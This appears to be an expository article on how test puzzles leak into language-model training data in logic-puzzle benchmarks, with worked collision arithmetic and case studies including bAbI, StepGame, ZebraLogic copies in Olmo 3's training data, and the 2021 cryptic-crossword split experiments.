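# Overlap between training and test puzzles in logic-puzzle benchmarks: causes, effect on scores, cleaning and reporting

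## Logic puzzles as tests of language models, and what counts as contamination

A logic puzzle is a set of rules and clues from which a solver can work out a single answer with little outside knowledge. Researchers use such puzzles to test how well language models reason. They collect hundreds or thousands of them into a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and report the share that each model solves. If a model's training data contained the same puzzles, a problem usually called contamination, its score partly measures recall rather than reasoning.

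Scores on puzzle benchmarks have risen fast. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1, the best model of early 2025, scored 81.0% on its benchmark of 1,000 puzzles. By December of that year, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) had reported a score of 96.1% on the same benchmark for Qwen 3 VL 32B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. Better reasoning or test puzzles in the training data could produce such a rise, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

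### Why researchers test with puzzles

The most obvious advantage of logic puzzles is that they are easy to mark. Each puzzle has one solution, so a program can check the model's answer without a human grader.

Benchmark designers can choose how difficult the puzzles are. ZebraLogic varies difficulty by size. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes per house allows (N!)^M arrangements before any clues are applied, which is 216 for a 3×3 puzzle and about 1.4 × 10^17 for a 6×6 one. *ClassicLogic* (2026) instead sets difficulty by the solving techniques allowed. Its generator (a program that produces puzzles of one kind) starts from a solved grid and removes clues, accepting each removal only if a solver limited to techniques up to the chosen level can still finish the puzzle.

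A generator can also supply new puzzles on demand. ZebraLogic's generator fills a grid at random, lists every clue that is true of the grid, and then tries to remove clues one by one. After each attempt, a solver checks that the remaining clues still allow only one solution. The process stops when no more clues can be removed.

Fresh puzzles should keep memorised answers out of the score, and Lin and colleagues list low leakage into training data as a requirement for a good reasoning test. But a generator helps only while someone keeps using it to make new puzzles. ZebraLogic's creators published a fixed set of 1,000 puzzles, and other researchers now test on that set. A few benchmarks replace their items periodically, including NPHardEval, which *SAT-RL* (2026) describes. The number of different puzzles a generator can produce also matters, and it varies enormously between puzzle types.

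### The puzzle types

A knights-and-knaves puzzle has two kinds of character. Knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones, and the solver has to work out who is which. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two characters, Oliver and Jacob. Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, in other words, that the two are of the same kind. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two differ and Oliver is again a knight. Since Oliver is a knight in both cases, his own statement is true, and Jacob is a knave.

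Xie and colleagues' generator controls the number of people, from two to eight in the published set, and how complicated each statement can be. Its solver tries every combination of knights and knaves and keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution. With eight people, the generator can produce about 10^24 different puzzles, roughly 30% of which have a single solution. So few two-person puzzles are possible that the published training set has 200 of them, compared with 1,000 for each larger size.

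Zebra puzzles, also called logic-grid puzzles, ask who lives in which house and with what attributes. A small one from ZebraLogic has three houses in a row, three people (Peter, Arnold and Eric), three drinks (tea, water and milk) and three hobbies (gardening, cooking and photography). It gives six clues:

- Arnold does not live in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer does not live in the first house.
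- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker does not live in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so cannot live in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. Eric, who drinks milk, therefore lives in house 3, and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold cannot live in house 1, so he is the cook. Peter lives in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer cannot live in house 1, so Peter is the gardener and Eric is the photographer.

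Sudoku asks the solver to fill a grid so that every row, column and marked box contains each digit once. The standard grid is 9×9 with 3×3 boxes, but researchers also use 6×6 grids with 2×3 boxes and 4×4 grids with 2×2 boxes. Models usually receive the grid as a string of digits, with zeros for empty cells. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) prints the 4×4 puzzle 0000 1004 2001 3142, which gives eight digits and has only one solution, 4213 1324 2431 3142. The hardest setting in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) gives four digits, the fewest that can determine a unique solution on a 4×4 grid. There are only 288 completed 4×4 grids, regardless of how many clues a generator leaves in.

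Cryptic crossword clues are word puzzles written by human setters, and they belong here because researchers measured the effect of overlap on them early, in 2021. A cryptic clue normally combines a definition of the answer with wordplay that leads to the same answer, and the solver has to find where one stops and the other starts. Efrat, Shaham and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptonite*, explain the clue "One doesn't like shifting earth (5)". "Shifting" signals an anagram of "earth", which gives HATER, and a hater is one who doesn't like. Newspapers have printed such clues for decades, and setters return to the same answers with much the same ideas. For example, "start of an attack" and "beginning assault" both lead to ONSET.

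The 2021 scores on these clues are outdated as a measure of ability. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a system that solved all seven puzzles of the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship without an error, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given each whole puzzle in one prompt, got every clue right in all 21 attempts. The 2021 comparison between ways of dividing the clues is still useful.

### Training sets, test sets and training stages

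Researchers divide a dataset into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to check whether the model has learned something general. Often they also set aside a small validation set for choosing between versions of the model. This division is called a split. A random split assigns each puzzle by chance, regardless of how similar it is to other puzzles. A disjoint split ensures that the training and test sets share nothing of a specified kind.

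In *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, Rozner, Potts and Mahowald (2021) split 142,380 clues from *The Guardian* both randomly and by answer. The random split put 60% of the clues in training and 20% each in validation and test. The disjoint split kept all clues with the same answer together, so an answer such as BERT could not appear in both training and test. A stricter version grouped answers by their first two letters, so a model could not use "abdicate" from training to solve a test clue for "abdicates".

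That picture fits a small model trained on one dataset. A large language model goes through several stages of training, and puzzles can enter at any of them. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient guide because its makers published the data for every stage:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, much of it from the web. For Olmo 3 this came to as much as 5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A shorter stage, midtraining, then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code.
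- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good responses. "Fine-tuning" on its own usually means further training of this kind on a narrower set of examples.
- In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method by its use of a fixed, rule-based checker where earlier methods used a learned judge.

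Puzzles suit this last stage, as they suit testing, because a program can mark them. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, for example, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 300 of Xie and colleagues' knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and an attempt earned credit for a correct answer and for intermediate steps that a solver confirmed as valid and new. Training then shifted the model towards attempts that scored above their group's average. The generators that supply tests now also supply training material, so developers have good reason to collect every puzzle set they can find.

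### What the training data held, and what the score then shows

Suppose a model solves 90% of a puzzle test. What the 90% shows depends on which puzzles it trained on.

The term "contamination" covers only cases where a language model trained on the test puzzles or on copies of them. The model may then have recalled some of the answers, or it may have reasoned its way to all of them, and its score doesn't show which. The score is therefore not a safe guide to how the model would do on puzzles it has not seen.

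Training on *other* puzzles from the same generator is practice, which is the purpose of a training set. A high score then supports the claim that the model can solve new puzzles of the same kind. Ali and colleagues tested on 700 knights-and-knaves puzzles from outside their training material, and their best model's score rose from 56% to 93%. That is evidence that the model learned a narrow skill, but it gives little reason to expect the model to cope with unfamiliar rules.

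A high score on a type of puzzle the model never trained on supports the broadest claim, that the model's reasoning carries over to something new. Popular puzzles such as Sudoku are so common on the web that models almost never meet this condition now. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025) tries to come close by using variants with unusual rules, on the grounds that these are rarer in training data than ordinary Sudoku. Because such variants may still appear in the training data, high scores on them support a narrower claim.

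In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of recall, practice on similar items, and broader ability. They split each benchmark in half, trained a model on copies of one half, and tested it on the originals of both halves and on a different benchmark from a related field. Recall can contribute to a gain on the half the model trained on, but a gain on the other half has to come from practice on similar items. Only a gain on the different benchmark suggests a broader ability. They concede that the comparison benchmarks were imperfect. The one they paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions.

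Practice is hard to distinguish from contamination when a puzzle type has few possible solutions. *What must be built in?* (2026) points out that there are only 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids, so a split by puzzle leaves every test solution in the training set too. The test puzzles are new in that different cells are blank, but a model could still identify the grid from the clues and fill in the rest from memory. Whether such a puzzle counts as a copy depends on the definition used, so a figure for overlap, the share of test puzzles with a copy in the training data, means little without that definition.

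### Inside one dataset, or anywhere in the training data

Overlap can arise in two places, and the remedies differ. The first is within a dataset's own split, when the published training set contains copies of puzzles in the published test set. Anyone with the dataset can check for this, and the dataset's makers can fix it by splitting the data again. This kind of overlap affects only models trained on that training set.

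Test puzzles can also enter a model's wider training data by some other route, which even a perfect split between training and test puzzles does not prevent. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of ZebraLogic test puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct models, an error that the Olmo team has since corrected. They could find the copies because the data were public. Most leading models' training data are not, so outsiders have to rely on indirect checks such as dates. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, set apart 254 human-written puzzles that appeared online after the training cutoffs of six of the nine models they tested. A late date rules out training on the post itself, but the poster may have retold an older puzzle that was in the training data.

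Whether a puzzle counts as contaminated can change from one study to the next. Ali and colleagues also split ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles, all published as a test, into 250 for training, 50 for validation and 700 for testing. The training and test puzzles are separate within their study, but anyone who later ran one of their trained models on the full ZebraLogic benchmark would be testing it on 250 puzzles from its own training.

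### Copies and lookalikes

Oliver and Jacob's puzzle is small enough to show what can count as a copy. Suppose it is in the test set, and one of the other versions below is in the training data. The lookalike comes from Xie and colleagues, and the renamed version substitutes uncommon names, as they did.

| Version | What the two people say | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test puzzle | Oliver says: "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says: "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." | Only Oliver is a knight |
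| Exact duplicate | The same words, perhaps with different spacing or line breaks | Only Oliver is a knight |
| Renamed copy | Caspian says: "Caspian is a knight and Isolde is a knave." Isolde says: "Caspian is a knight if and only if Isolde is a knight." | Only Caspian is a knight |
| Lookalike | Oliver says: "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight." Jacob says: "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." | Both are knights |

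The renamed copy changes six words but leaves the reasoning the same. Puzzles related in this way are equivalent. The lookalike is a near-duplicate of the test puzzle's text, but its one changed word changes the answer. Oliver is still a knight, so what he says about Jacob is still true, but now he says Jacob is a knight. A search that counts matching words would therefore rank the lookalike as the closer copy, whereas anyone removing puzzles whose solutions give away the test answer would want the renamed copy to rank closer.

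In Sudoku, renaming means swapping digits. Swapping every 1 and 4 in the earlier example turns 0000 1004 2001 3142 into 0000 4001 2004 3412, which requires the same deductions in the same cells. Moving rows, columns or boxes in permitted ways can disguise a grid further, so *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) counts verbatim matches separately from matches up to symmetry. Deciding exactly which changes preserve a puzzle takes a formal test for each puzzle type.

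A copy of a puzzle can also have an entirely different story. Suppose there are two machines, and a sound machine displays only true messages while a faulty one displays only false ones. The first displays that it is sound and the second is faulty; the second displays that both are sound or both are faulty. This puzzle shares almost no wording with the island puzzle, but the deduction is the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a copy a semantic duplicate, meaning a training item that shares the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. That definition is workable for programming problems, where they did most of their searching. It is harder to apply to puzzles, because trying every combination of knights and knaves solves every puzzle on the island. If sharing that method made two puzzles duplicates, every puzzle of the type would be a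 duplicate of every other, and ordinary practice would count as contamination. For puzzles, the shared core therefore has to be the particular arrangement of statements or clues.

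## How the same puzzle ends up in both training and test data

A random split, even when done correctly, can put copies of the same puzzle in both training and test data. This happens when a generator can produce only a few hundred different puzzles and so soon repeats some of them. Dataset builders add more copies when they reuse a story or a set of clues, as do developers when they gather training data without checking it against the tests they report scores on.

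### Chance repeats in small puzzle spaces

Suppose a generator can produce M kinds of puzzle, where two puzzles are of the same kind if the chosen definition treats them as copies. Suppose also that every kind is equally likely and that each draw is independent of the others. Now take one test puzzle and n training puzzles. A single training puzzle is of a different kind from the test puzzle with probability 1 − 1/M, and all n of them are of a different kind with probability (1 − 1/M)^n. The test puzzle therefore has at least one copy in training with probability

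1 − (1 − 1/M)^n

This is also the expected share of test puzzles that have a copy in the training data, whatever the size of the test set. When M is large, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−n/M), so the share depends on the ratio of n to M. If there are a tenth as many training puzzles as kinds, about 10% of test puzzles have a copy. The share is 63% when the two numbers are equal and 95% when there are three times as many training puzzles as kinds.

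Overlap is easy to check in 4×4 Sudoku, the smallest size. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* generated 2,000 different 4×4 puzzles and split them at random into 1,700 for training and 300 for testing. The generator rejected any puzzle identical to an earlier one, so no test puzzle appeared in training. But there are only 288 completed 4×4 grids, so many puzzles share a solution. If two puzzles count as copies when they have the same solution, then M is 288 and n is 1,700, and the probability that a test solution is missing from training is (287/288)^1700, or 0.27%. About 299 of the 300 test solutions should therefore also appear in training. An audit of the split found that 298 did.

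Real generators seldom produce every kind equally often. If kind i comes up with probability p_i, then a test puzzle is of kind i with probability p_i and has a copy with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected share:

Σ p_i[1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

The share of test puzzles with a copy in the training set can be much higher when a generator produces some kinds of puzzle more often than others. With 1,000 equally likely kinds and a training set of 100 puzzles, 9.5% of test puzzles have a copy. If ten of those kinds account for half of all draws, the share rises to 52%, because those ten make up half the test set and nearly all of them also appear in the training set.

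Once training puzzles outnumber kinds by more than about two to one, drawing some kinds slightly more often than others reduces overlap instead of increasing it, because only the rare kinds are still likely to be missing from training. This may have happened with the 4×4 grids. Suppose a program fills a grid row by row, picks at random among the digits still allowed, and backs up when it gets stuck. Some second rows leave four ways to finish the grid and others leave two, but the program chooses between second rows evenly. It therefore produces 96 of the 288 grids twice as often as the other 192. With those probabilities, the formula predicts 298.2 recurring solutions instead of 299.2. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* describes its generator as randomised backtracking, which is consistent with this explanation. But two missing solutions are too few to confirm it, since perfectly even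 draws would leave two or more missing in about one split in five.

The value of M in the formula depends on what counts as a copy, and this choice can change the result completely. The *4x4 Sudoku Dataset*, a public collection that several teams have used to train and test language models, has 1,000,000 training puzzles and 500 test puzzles. *What must be built in?* counts 13,579,680 possible 4×4 puzzles with a single solution. These fall into 565,820 families, each containing 24 puzzles that differ only in how the digits are labelled. If the dataset's puzzles were drawn independently, with every possible puzzle equally likely, the expected overlap would be as follows.

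| Two puzzles count as copies if they have | Kinds (M) | Expected overlap | Test puzzles with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same digits in the same cells | 13,579,680 | 7.1% | about 36 of 500 |
| The same digits in the same cells after relabelling | 565,820 | 83% | about 415 of 500 |
| The same solution | 288 | 100% | 500 of 500 |

Removing exact duplicates would bring the first figure to zero, barely change the second and leave the third unchanged. This is why rejecting repeated puzzles did not help with the 1,700 and 300.

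Chance repeats matter only when there are few possible puzzles, as with two-person knights-and-knaves. Ordinary 9×9 Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10^21 completed grids, so the probability that a given test solution also appears among the solutions to a million random training puzzles is less than one in a thousand trillion. If one does appear, the cause is almost certainly something other than chance.

### Copies made while building the dataset

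Dataset builders often write several questions about one story, because a story takes more work to produce than a question. For example, the zebra puzzle with Peter, Arnold and Eric could be used for one question about who drinks tea and another about who lives in the second house. Both questions use the same six clues, and anyone who works out the full grid for one can read the answer to the other from it.

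When a benchmark has several questions about each story and its builders split the questions at random, almost every test question shares its story with a training question. If each story has five questions and 80% of all questions go to training, a test question's story is missing from training only when the other four questions are also in the test set. The probability of that is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, so 99.84% of test questions use a story that also appears in the training data.

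The same arithmetic applies when builders make extra versions of their puzzles before splitting them. This is called augmentation, and renaming the people in a zebra puzzle or relabelling the digits in a Sudoku is an easy way to do it. With only three versions of each puzzle and the same 80% split, 96% of test puzzles have another version in training. Builders can avoid this by splitting first and augmenting only the training puzzles. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* did so for its 9×9 puzzles, and no relabelled training puzzle could then match a test puzzle.

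Templates cause less visible overlap. Many generators fill names into stock sentences, and if the names and relations are few, whole items recur. The best-documented case is bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston and colleagues published in 2016. Task 17 is about the relative positions of objects, and task 19 is about finding a path from one place to another. In *StepGame*, Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) checked both tasks, each of which has 10,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples. They point out that every text uses the same four named things, in both training and test data, and that only four relations appear.

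Shi and colleagues found that 23.2% of the test samples for task 17 also appear in the training set. For task 19, they found an overlap of 80.2% after cutting each sample down to the question and the sentences needed to answer it, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Shortening the task 17 samples in the same way could have raised the task 17 figure but not lowered it, since identical samples stay identical. Shi and colleagues write that most test samples appear in training, which their figures support for task 19 but not for task 17.

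Solving the collision formula for the number of different items shows how narrow these generators were. With 10,000 training samples, an overlap of 23.2% corresponds to uniform draws from about 38,000 different items, and an overlap of 80.2% to draws from only about 6,200.

Five earlier neural networks had scored between 97% and 99% on task 17, and Shi and colleagues attributed such results to flaws in bAbI rather than to reasoning. Overlap alone can't explain these scores, at least when only copies of whole samples are counted. Task 17 asks yes-or-no questions, so a network that recalled every copied sample and guessed on the rest would score about 62%. The other 35 points or more must have come from skill at the task or from other regularities in the data, such as the four unchanging names. Recall could explain much more of the score on task 19.

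Shi and colleagues built StepGame as a replacement. Each story describes a chain of k spatial relations among k + 1 things, using 26 possible names and eight possible relations, and the question asks for the relation between two of the things. There are 10,400 possible one-step items (650 ordered pairs of names × 8 relations × 2 question directions) and more than 23 million possible two-step items.

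StepGame's training set has 10,000 samples of each length from one to five steps. Shi and colleagues repeated their count on StepGame and found that 1.09% of test items appeared in training, all of them one-step items. Without the one-step items, the overlap fell to 0%. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts about four copies among 10,000 two-step test items, too few to show in a rounded percentage.

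For StepGame's one-step stories, random sampling predicts much more overlap than the audit found. If 10,000 training samples are drawn evenly from 10,400 possibilities, 62% of one-step test items should have a copy in the training set. The test set has 10,000 items at each of ten lengths, so the audit's overall overlap of 1.09% equals about 11% of the one-step items, assuming every copied item is one-step. Either the generator discarded many repeats, or the audit counted items differently from how the 10,400 possibilities were counted. StepGame's overall figure is also low partly because one-step items make up only a tenth of the test.

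StepGame's templates make duplicate items hard to find. Crowdworkers wrote 23 to 27 wordings for each relation, and the program picks one at random for each sentence. Two copies of the same one-step item therefore share their wording only about one time in 25, so a search for matching text would miss nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing items before the program turned them into sentences. Anyone with only the finished text would first have to convert the sentences back into relations.

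Later works repeat the bAbI findings. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) mentions the leak as one of bAbI's known problems, and a doctoral thesis by Shi (2025), *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, gives the same percentages. Both rely on the count in the StepGame paper, so they do not confirm it independently.

### Test puzzles that arrive from outside

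Researchers themselves sometimes put test puzzles into training data, usually because a benchmark comes without a training set. Ali and colleagues, for example, trained on 250 ZebraLogic puzzles because ZebraLogic has only a test set. For knights-and-knaves puzzles and a collection of analytical reasoning problems from law-school admission tests, they used the official test sets and took their training puzzles from elsewhere.

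Recalling those 250 puzzles could noticeably raise a model's later score on the full benchmark. Their best model solved 77.85% of the 700 puzzles they had held back. If it solved every puzzle it had trained on and 77.85% of the other 750, it would score 83.4% on the full benchmark, a gain of 5.5 points from recall alone. The 250 puzzles could also reach other models if another team added them to a larger training collection under a new name.

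People also republish puzzles when they post copies of datasets, print examples in papers or write up solutions, and developers who collect web text for pretraining gather all of it. The page for the *4x4 Sudoku Dataset* lists three papers that used the puzzles and prints sample puzzles with their completed grids. A few examples like these make little difference to a test of 500, but a complete copy of a test set with its answers can make a large one.

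Overlap that comes from merging datasets is probably the hardest to trace, because developers build training data from collections that other people assembled. Ettinger and colleagues list more than 2.1 million prompts for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3's Instruct models. Of these, 159,882 are labelled "Logic Puzzles" and 310,572 are labelled "Verifiable Reasoning", together over a fifth of the total. A reader can't determine from these labels which puzzles are included or whether any came from a test set.

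A prompt that enters the training data at one stage can also be reused in later stages. The Olmo team drew most of its preference-tuning prompts from the fine-tuning collection. For reinforcement learning, it had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts from an older collection to make them clearer. If one of those prompts had been an exact copy of a test puzzle, a search for matching text would probably no longer find it after the rewrite.

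### The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct models. Among puzzles of size 4×4 and larger, the share was 70% or more. The 70% figure applies only to these larger puzzles, although an appendix to the paper introduces the finding as duplicates of 70% of ZebraLogic.

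Chance can't have produced these copies. The reinforcement-learning data held 171,950 prompts. A 6×6 puzzle has 1.4 × 10^17 possible arrangements, so even if every prompt had been a freshly generated 6×6 puzzle, the chance that any of them shared a given test puzzle's arrangement would have been about one in a trillion. Chance repeats would also be most common among the smallest puzzles, but these copies were most common among the larger ones. Somebody must have copied all or a large part of the test set into a training collection.

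How it got from there into Olmo 3 is unclear. The Olmo team's report lists ten sources for this data, covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, and none of them is ZebraLogic or a logic-puzzle collection by name. According to a footnote, the team tried an automatic checker for puzzle answers and dropped it because it did not improve results. The team was therefore working with puzzle prompts of some kind during development, but these may not have been the leaked ones.

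The size pattern suggests that whoever compiled the source collection may have removed puzzles that models found easy, which would leave mostly larger ones. Such filtering is common. For its 7B Think model, the Olmo team removed prompts that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts, although it skipped this step for the Instruct models.

The report gives more detail on how the copies could have gone unnoticed. The team says it checked all prompts used for preference tuning of the Think models against its evaluation suites. Its description of the reinforcement-learning data covers choosing prompts, filtering them by difficulty and mixing the sources, but includes no such check. This is consistent with the results of Spiesberger and colleagues, who found no copies of ZebraLogic in the preference data for the Instruct models.

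Spiesberger and colleagues say that the Olmo team "have since fixed this error", but not what the team changed or which source contained the puzzles. Deleting the puzzles from the dataset cleans it for future use, but doesn't change models already trained on them unless they are retrained.

### How much the duplicates added to the score

The Olmo team tested its 7B Instruct model on ZebraLogic after each of the last three training stages, averaging three runs each time. The model scored 18.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the first rise, of 10.4 points, to better general reasoning, because they found no copies of the test puzzles in the preference data. They think the second rise, of 4.5 points, probably came from training directly on ZebraLogic puzzles.

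The model would probably have gained some of those 4.5 points without the leaked puzzles. Reinforcement learning also raised its scores on most other tests of mathematics, code and reasoning, and nobody has reported finding items from those tests in this training data.

| Benchmark | What it tests | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Zebra puzzles | 28.4 | 32.9 | +4.5 |
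| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.6 | 87.3 | +7.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 20.4 | 32.5 | +12.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 18.8 | 29.5 | +10.7 |
| BigBenchHard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 69.3 | 71.2 | +1.9 |
| AGI Eval English | Questions from human exams | 64.0 | 64.4 | +0.4 |

The mathematics and programming scores overstate how much a general improvement in reasoning might have raised zebra-puzzle scores, because the training data contained a lot of mathematics and code. The last two rows are a closer guide, and they suggest a gain of a point or two.

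A little algebra shows what has to be true if the duplicates are to explain the rise. Let d be the change in score on the puzzles with copies in the training data and u the change on the rest. Taking the share with copies as 49.5%,

0.495d + 0.505u = 4.5

If the uncopied puzzles did not improve, the copied half must have risen by 9 points, and d is about 9 points. If the uncopied puzzles rose by 2 points, in line with BigBenchHard, d is about 7. If both halves rose by 4.5 points, the copies made no visible difference.

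The copies account for 0.495 × (d − u) points of the 4.5-point rise, where d and u are the model's improvements on the copied and uncopied puzzles. This equals 4.5 − u, so the copies' contribution depends only on u. If u is 2, the copies account for about 2.5 points.

Two things could change that estimate. Training on the copied puzzles may have helped with the others too, as it did when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of the benchmark. Part of u would then also be due to the copies, and 4.5 − u would be too low. The 49.5% share is also a minimum, and if the true share is larger, the rise on each copied puzzle would be smaller.

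The training method, however, can limit the effect of copied puzzles. The Olmo team's procedure skips any prompt on which all of the model's attempts earn the same reward, so the model learned nothing from a copied puzzle it failed every time. The copies were most common among the larger puzzles, which a model that solves 28% of the benchmark would mostly fail, so many of them may have had no effect.

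The team's larger Instruct model, with 32 billion parameters, gained 10.6 points on ZebraLogic at the same stage, from 51.1% to 61.7%. If it trained on the same copies and improved only on those puzzles, its accuracy on them would have had to rise by about 21 points. A stronger model solves more of the large puzzles at least some of the time, so it could have learned from more of the copies. But its AIME 2025 score rose by 34.6 points over the same stage, and a general improvement that large could also have carried over to zebra puzzles.

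Totals for the whole benchmark can't separate these explanations. Scoring the copied and uncopied puzzles separately, before and after reinforcement learning, would give d and u directly. Comparing puzzles of the same size would also help, because the copied ones are larger on average and so probably harder.

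## How far scores fall when overlapping puzzles are taken out

Scores on the copied and uncopied puzzles always combine into the full score in the same way. Let c be the overlap, A_copied the share of the copied puzzles that a model solves, and A_clean the share it solves of the rest. Its score on the full test set is then

A_full = c·A_copied + (1 − c)·A_clean

Subtracting A_clean from both sides gives the drop in score when someone removes the copies:

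A_full − A_clean = c·(A_copied − A_clean)

A large drop therefore needs both a large overlap and a wide gap between the two groups. Suppose a model solves 50% of the uncopied puzzles. Its full score would be:

| Overlap | If it solves 70% of the copies | If it solves all the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 52% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |

With an overlap of 1%, even perfect recall adds only half a point. Anyone who knows the full score and the overlap can also work out the worst case, by assuming that the model solved every copy:

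A_clean ≥ (A_full − c)/(1 − c)

If a model scores 90% on the full test set and 5% of the puzzles overlap, its cleaned score is at least 89.5%. StepGame's overlap of 1.09% can have added at most about a point to any score. But in bAbI's task 19, where the overlap is 80.2%, a model with a full score of 85% could have a cleaned score as low as 24%.

These limits cover only the copies that a search has found. Any it missed stay among the "clean" puzzles, where they raise A_clean and make the drop look smaller. A small drop is also weak evidence that a benchmark is good. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-tumour scan collections, calculates the same kind of drop and warns that people routinely misread a value near zero as a sign of a sound benchmark. The drop will be near zero if the test is so easy that a model solves nearly everything, copied or not, or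 if the remaining items share some other giveaway with the training data.

### The crossword experiments of 2021

The largest measured drops come from cryptic crosswords, where the training and test sets shared answers but not clues. Efrat and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on about 470,000 clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*. It solved 56.16% of the test clues with a random split, but 7.64% when no answer appeared in both training and test.

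A rule-based solver solved 8.43% of the same random test set and 8.58% of the disjoint one. It uses a hand-written grammar of clue types and learns nothing from the training clues, so overlap cannot raise its score. The two test sets were therefore about equally hard, at least for that solver, and T5-Large's fall of 48.5 points must have come mostly from the change in its training data.

On the random split, T5-Large's accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the number of times the answer had appeared in training. This would be expected if the model was reusing answers from similar clues, but frequent answers may also be easier words, which could explain part of the rise.

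Rozner and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Guardian* with the smaller T5-base. It solved 16.0% of the validation clues on a random split, but only 3.0% of those whose answer was missing from the training set. They then retrained it on disjoint splits. It scored 3.3% on the split by answer and 1.1% on the stricter split by the answer's first two letters. The test-set results were within 0.3 points of these. They also compared T5 with simpler methods on the test set:

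| Method | Random split | Split by first two letters |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary search on the clue's first and last words | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Rule-based solver | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Answer of the most similar training clue | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| T5-base | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| T5-base with preparatory training | 21.8% | 6.5% |

The third method can only repeat answers from the training set, so it must score zero on a disjoint split. It scored 6.1% on the random split through simple lookup alone. The two methods that do not learn from the training clues scored the same on both splits.

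T5-base still missed most clues with familiar answers. The 142,380 *Guardian* clues have only 55,783 different answers. With 60% of clues in training, an answer with k clues has on average k × 0.4^(k−1) clues for which none of the others is in training, and this average is never more than one. At most 39% of test clues can therefore be expected to have unfamiliar answers, and at least 61% familiar ones. T5-base scored 16.3% overall and 2.8% on unfamiliar answers, so by the identity its accuracy on familiar answers was at most about 25%.

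Answers repeat more often in *Cryptonite*, which has 5.8 clues per answer against 2.55 in the *Guardian* data. This probably helps explain why the random-split score is much higher on *Cryptonite*, although the model used there, T5-Large, was also bigger and had over five times as many training clues.

The preparatory training in the last row of the table used ordinary American crossword clues and scrambled words. When Rozner and colleagues tried it with T5-Large on *Cryptonite*, the score on the random split barely changed, from 53.2% to 52.1%. The training raised the score from 10.9% to 19.9% on the answer-disjoint split and from 4.9% to 12.8% on the split by first two letters. This benefit would not have been visible from the random split alone.

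### Comparing subsets and retraining

Rozner and colleagues measured the effect of overlap in two ways. They scored one trained model separately on copied and uncopied items (a subset comparison), and they retrained the model without the copies to see how its score changed (a retraining comparison). The two methods gave nearly the same result, 3.0% and 3.3%, but they won't always agree, because they measure different things and have different sources of error.

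A subset comparison measures how much better a model does on the copied items than on the rest. It requires no new training, so outsiders can use it on a finished model if they know which items are copies. However, the copied items may be easier or harder to begin with. In StepGame, every copy was a one-step item, the easiest kind, so a model with no recall would probably still score higher on the copies. The ZebraLogic copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found were mostly larger puzzles, which would hide some of the benefit of recall.

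The crossword data may have a similar problem. On a random split, test clues whose answers don't appear in training tend to have rare answers, which may be harder to find. T5-base's ten best guesses included the right answer for 9.7% of these clues. After retraining on the answer-disjoint split, whose test set also includes common answers, the figure was 12.9%. A simple check is to score a solver that never saw the training data on both the copied items and the rest. If it also does better on the copied items, some of the gap is due to differences in difficulty.

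Retraining shows what the same training method would have achieved without the copies. This is closer to what most people want to know, but removing copies changes the training data in other ways. The new training set may be smaller or less varied, and the model may learn something false about the test from it.

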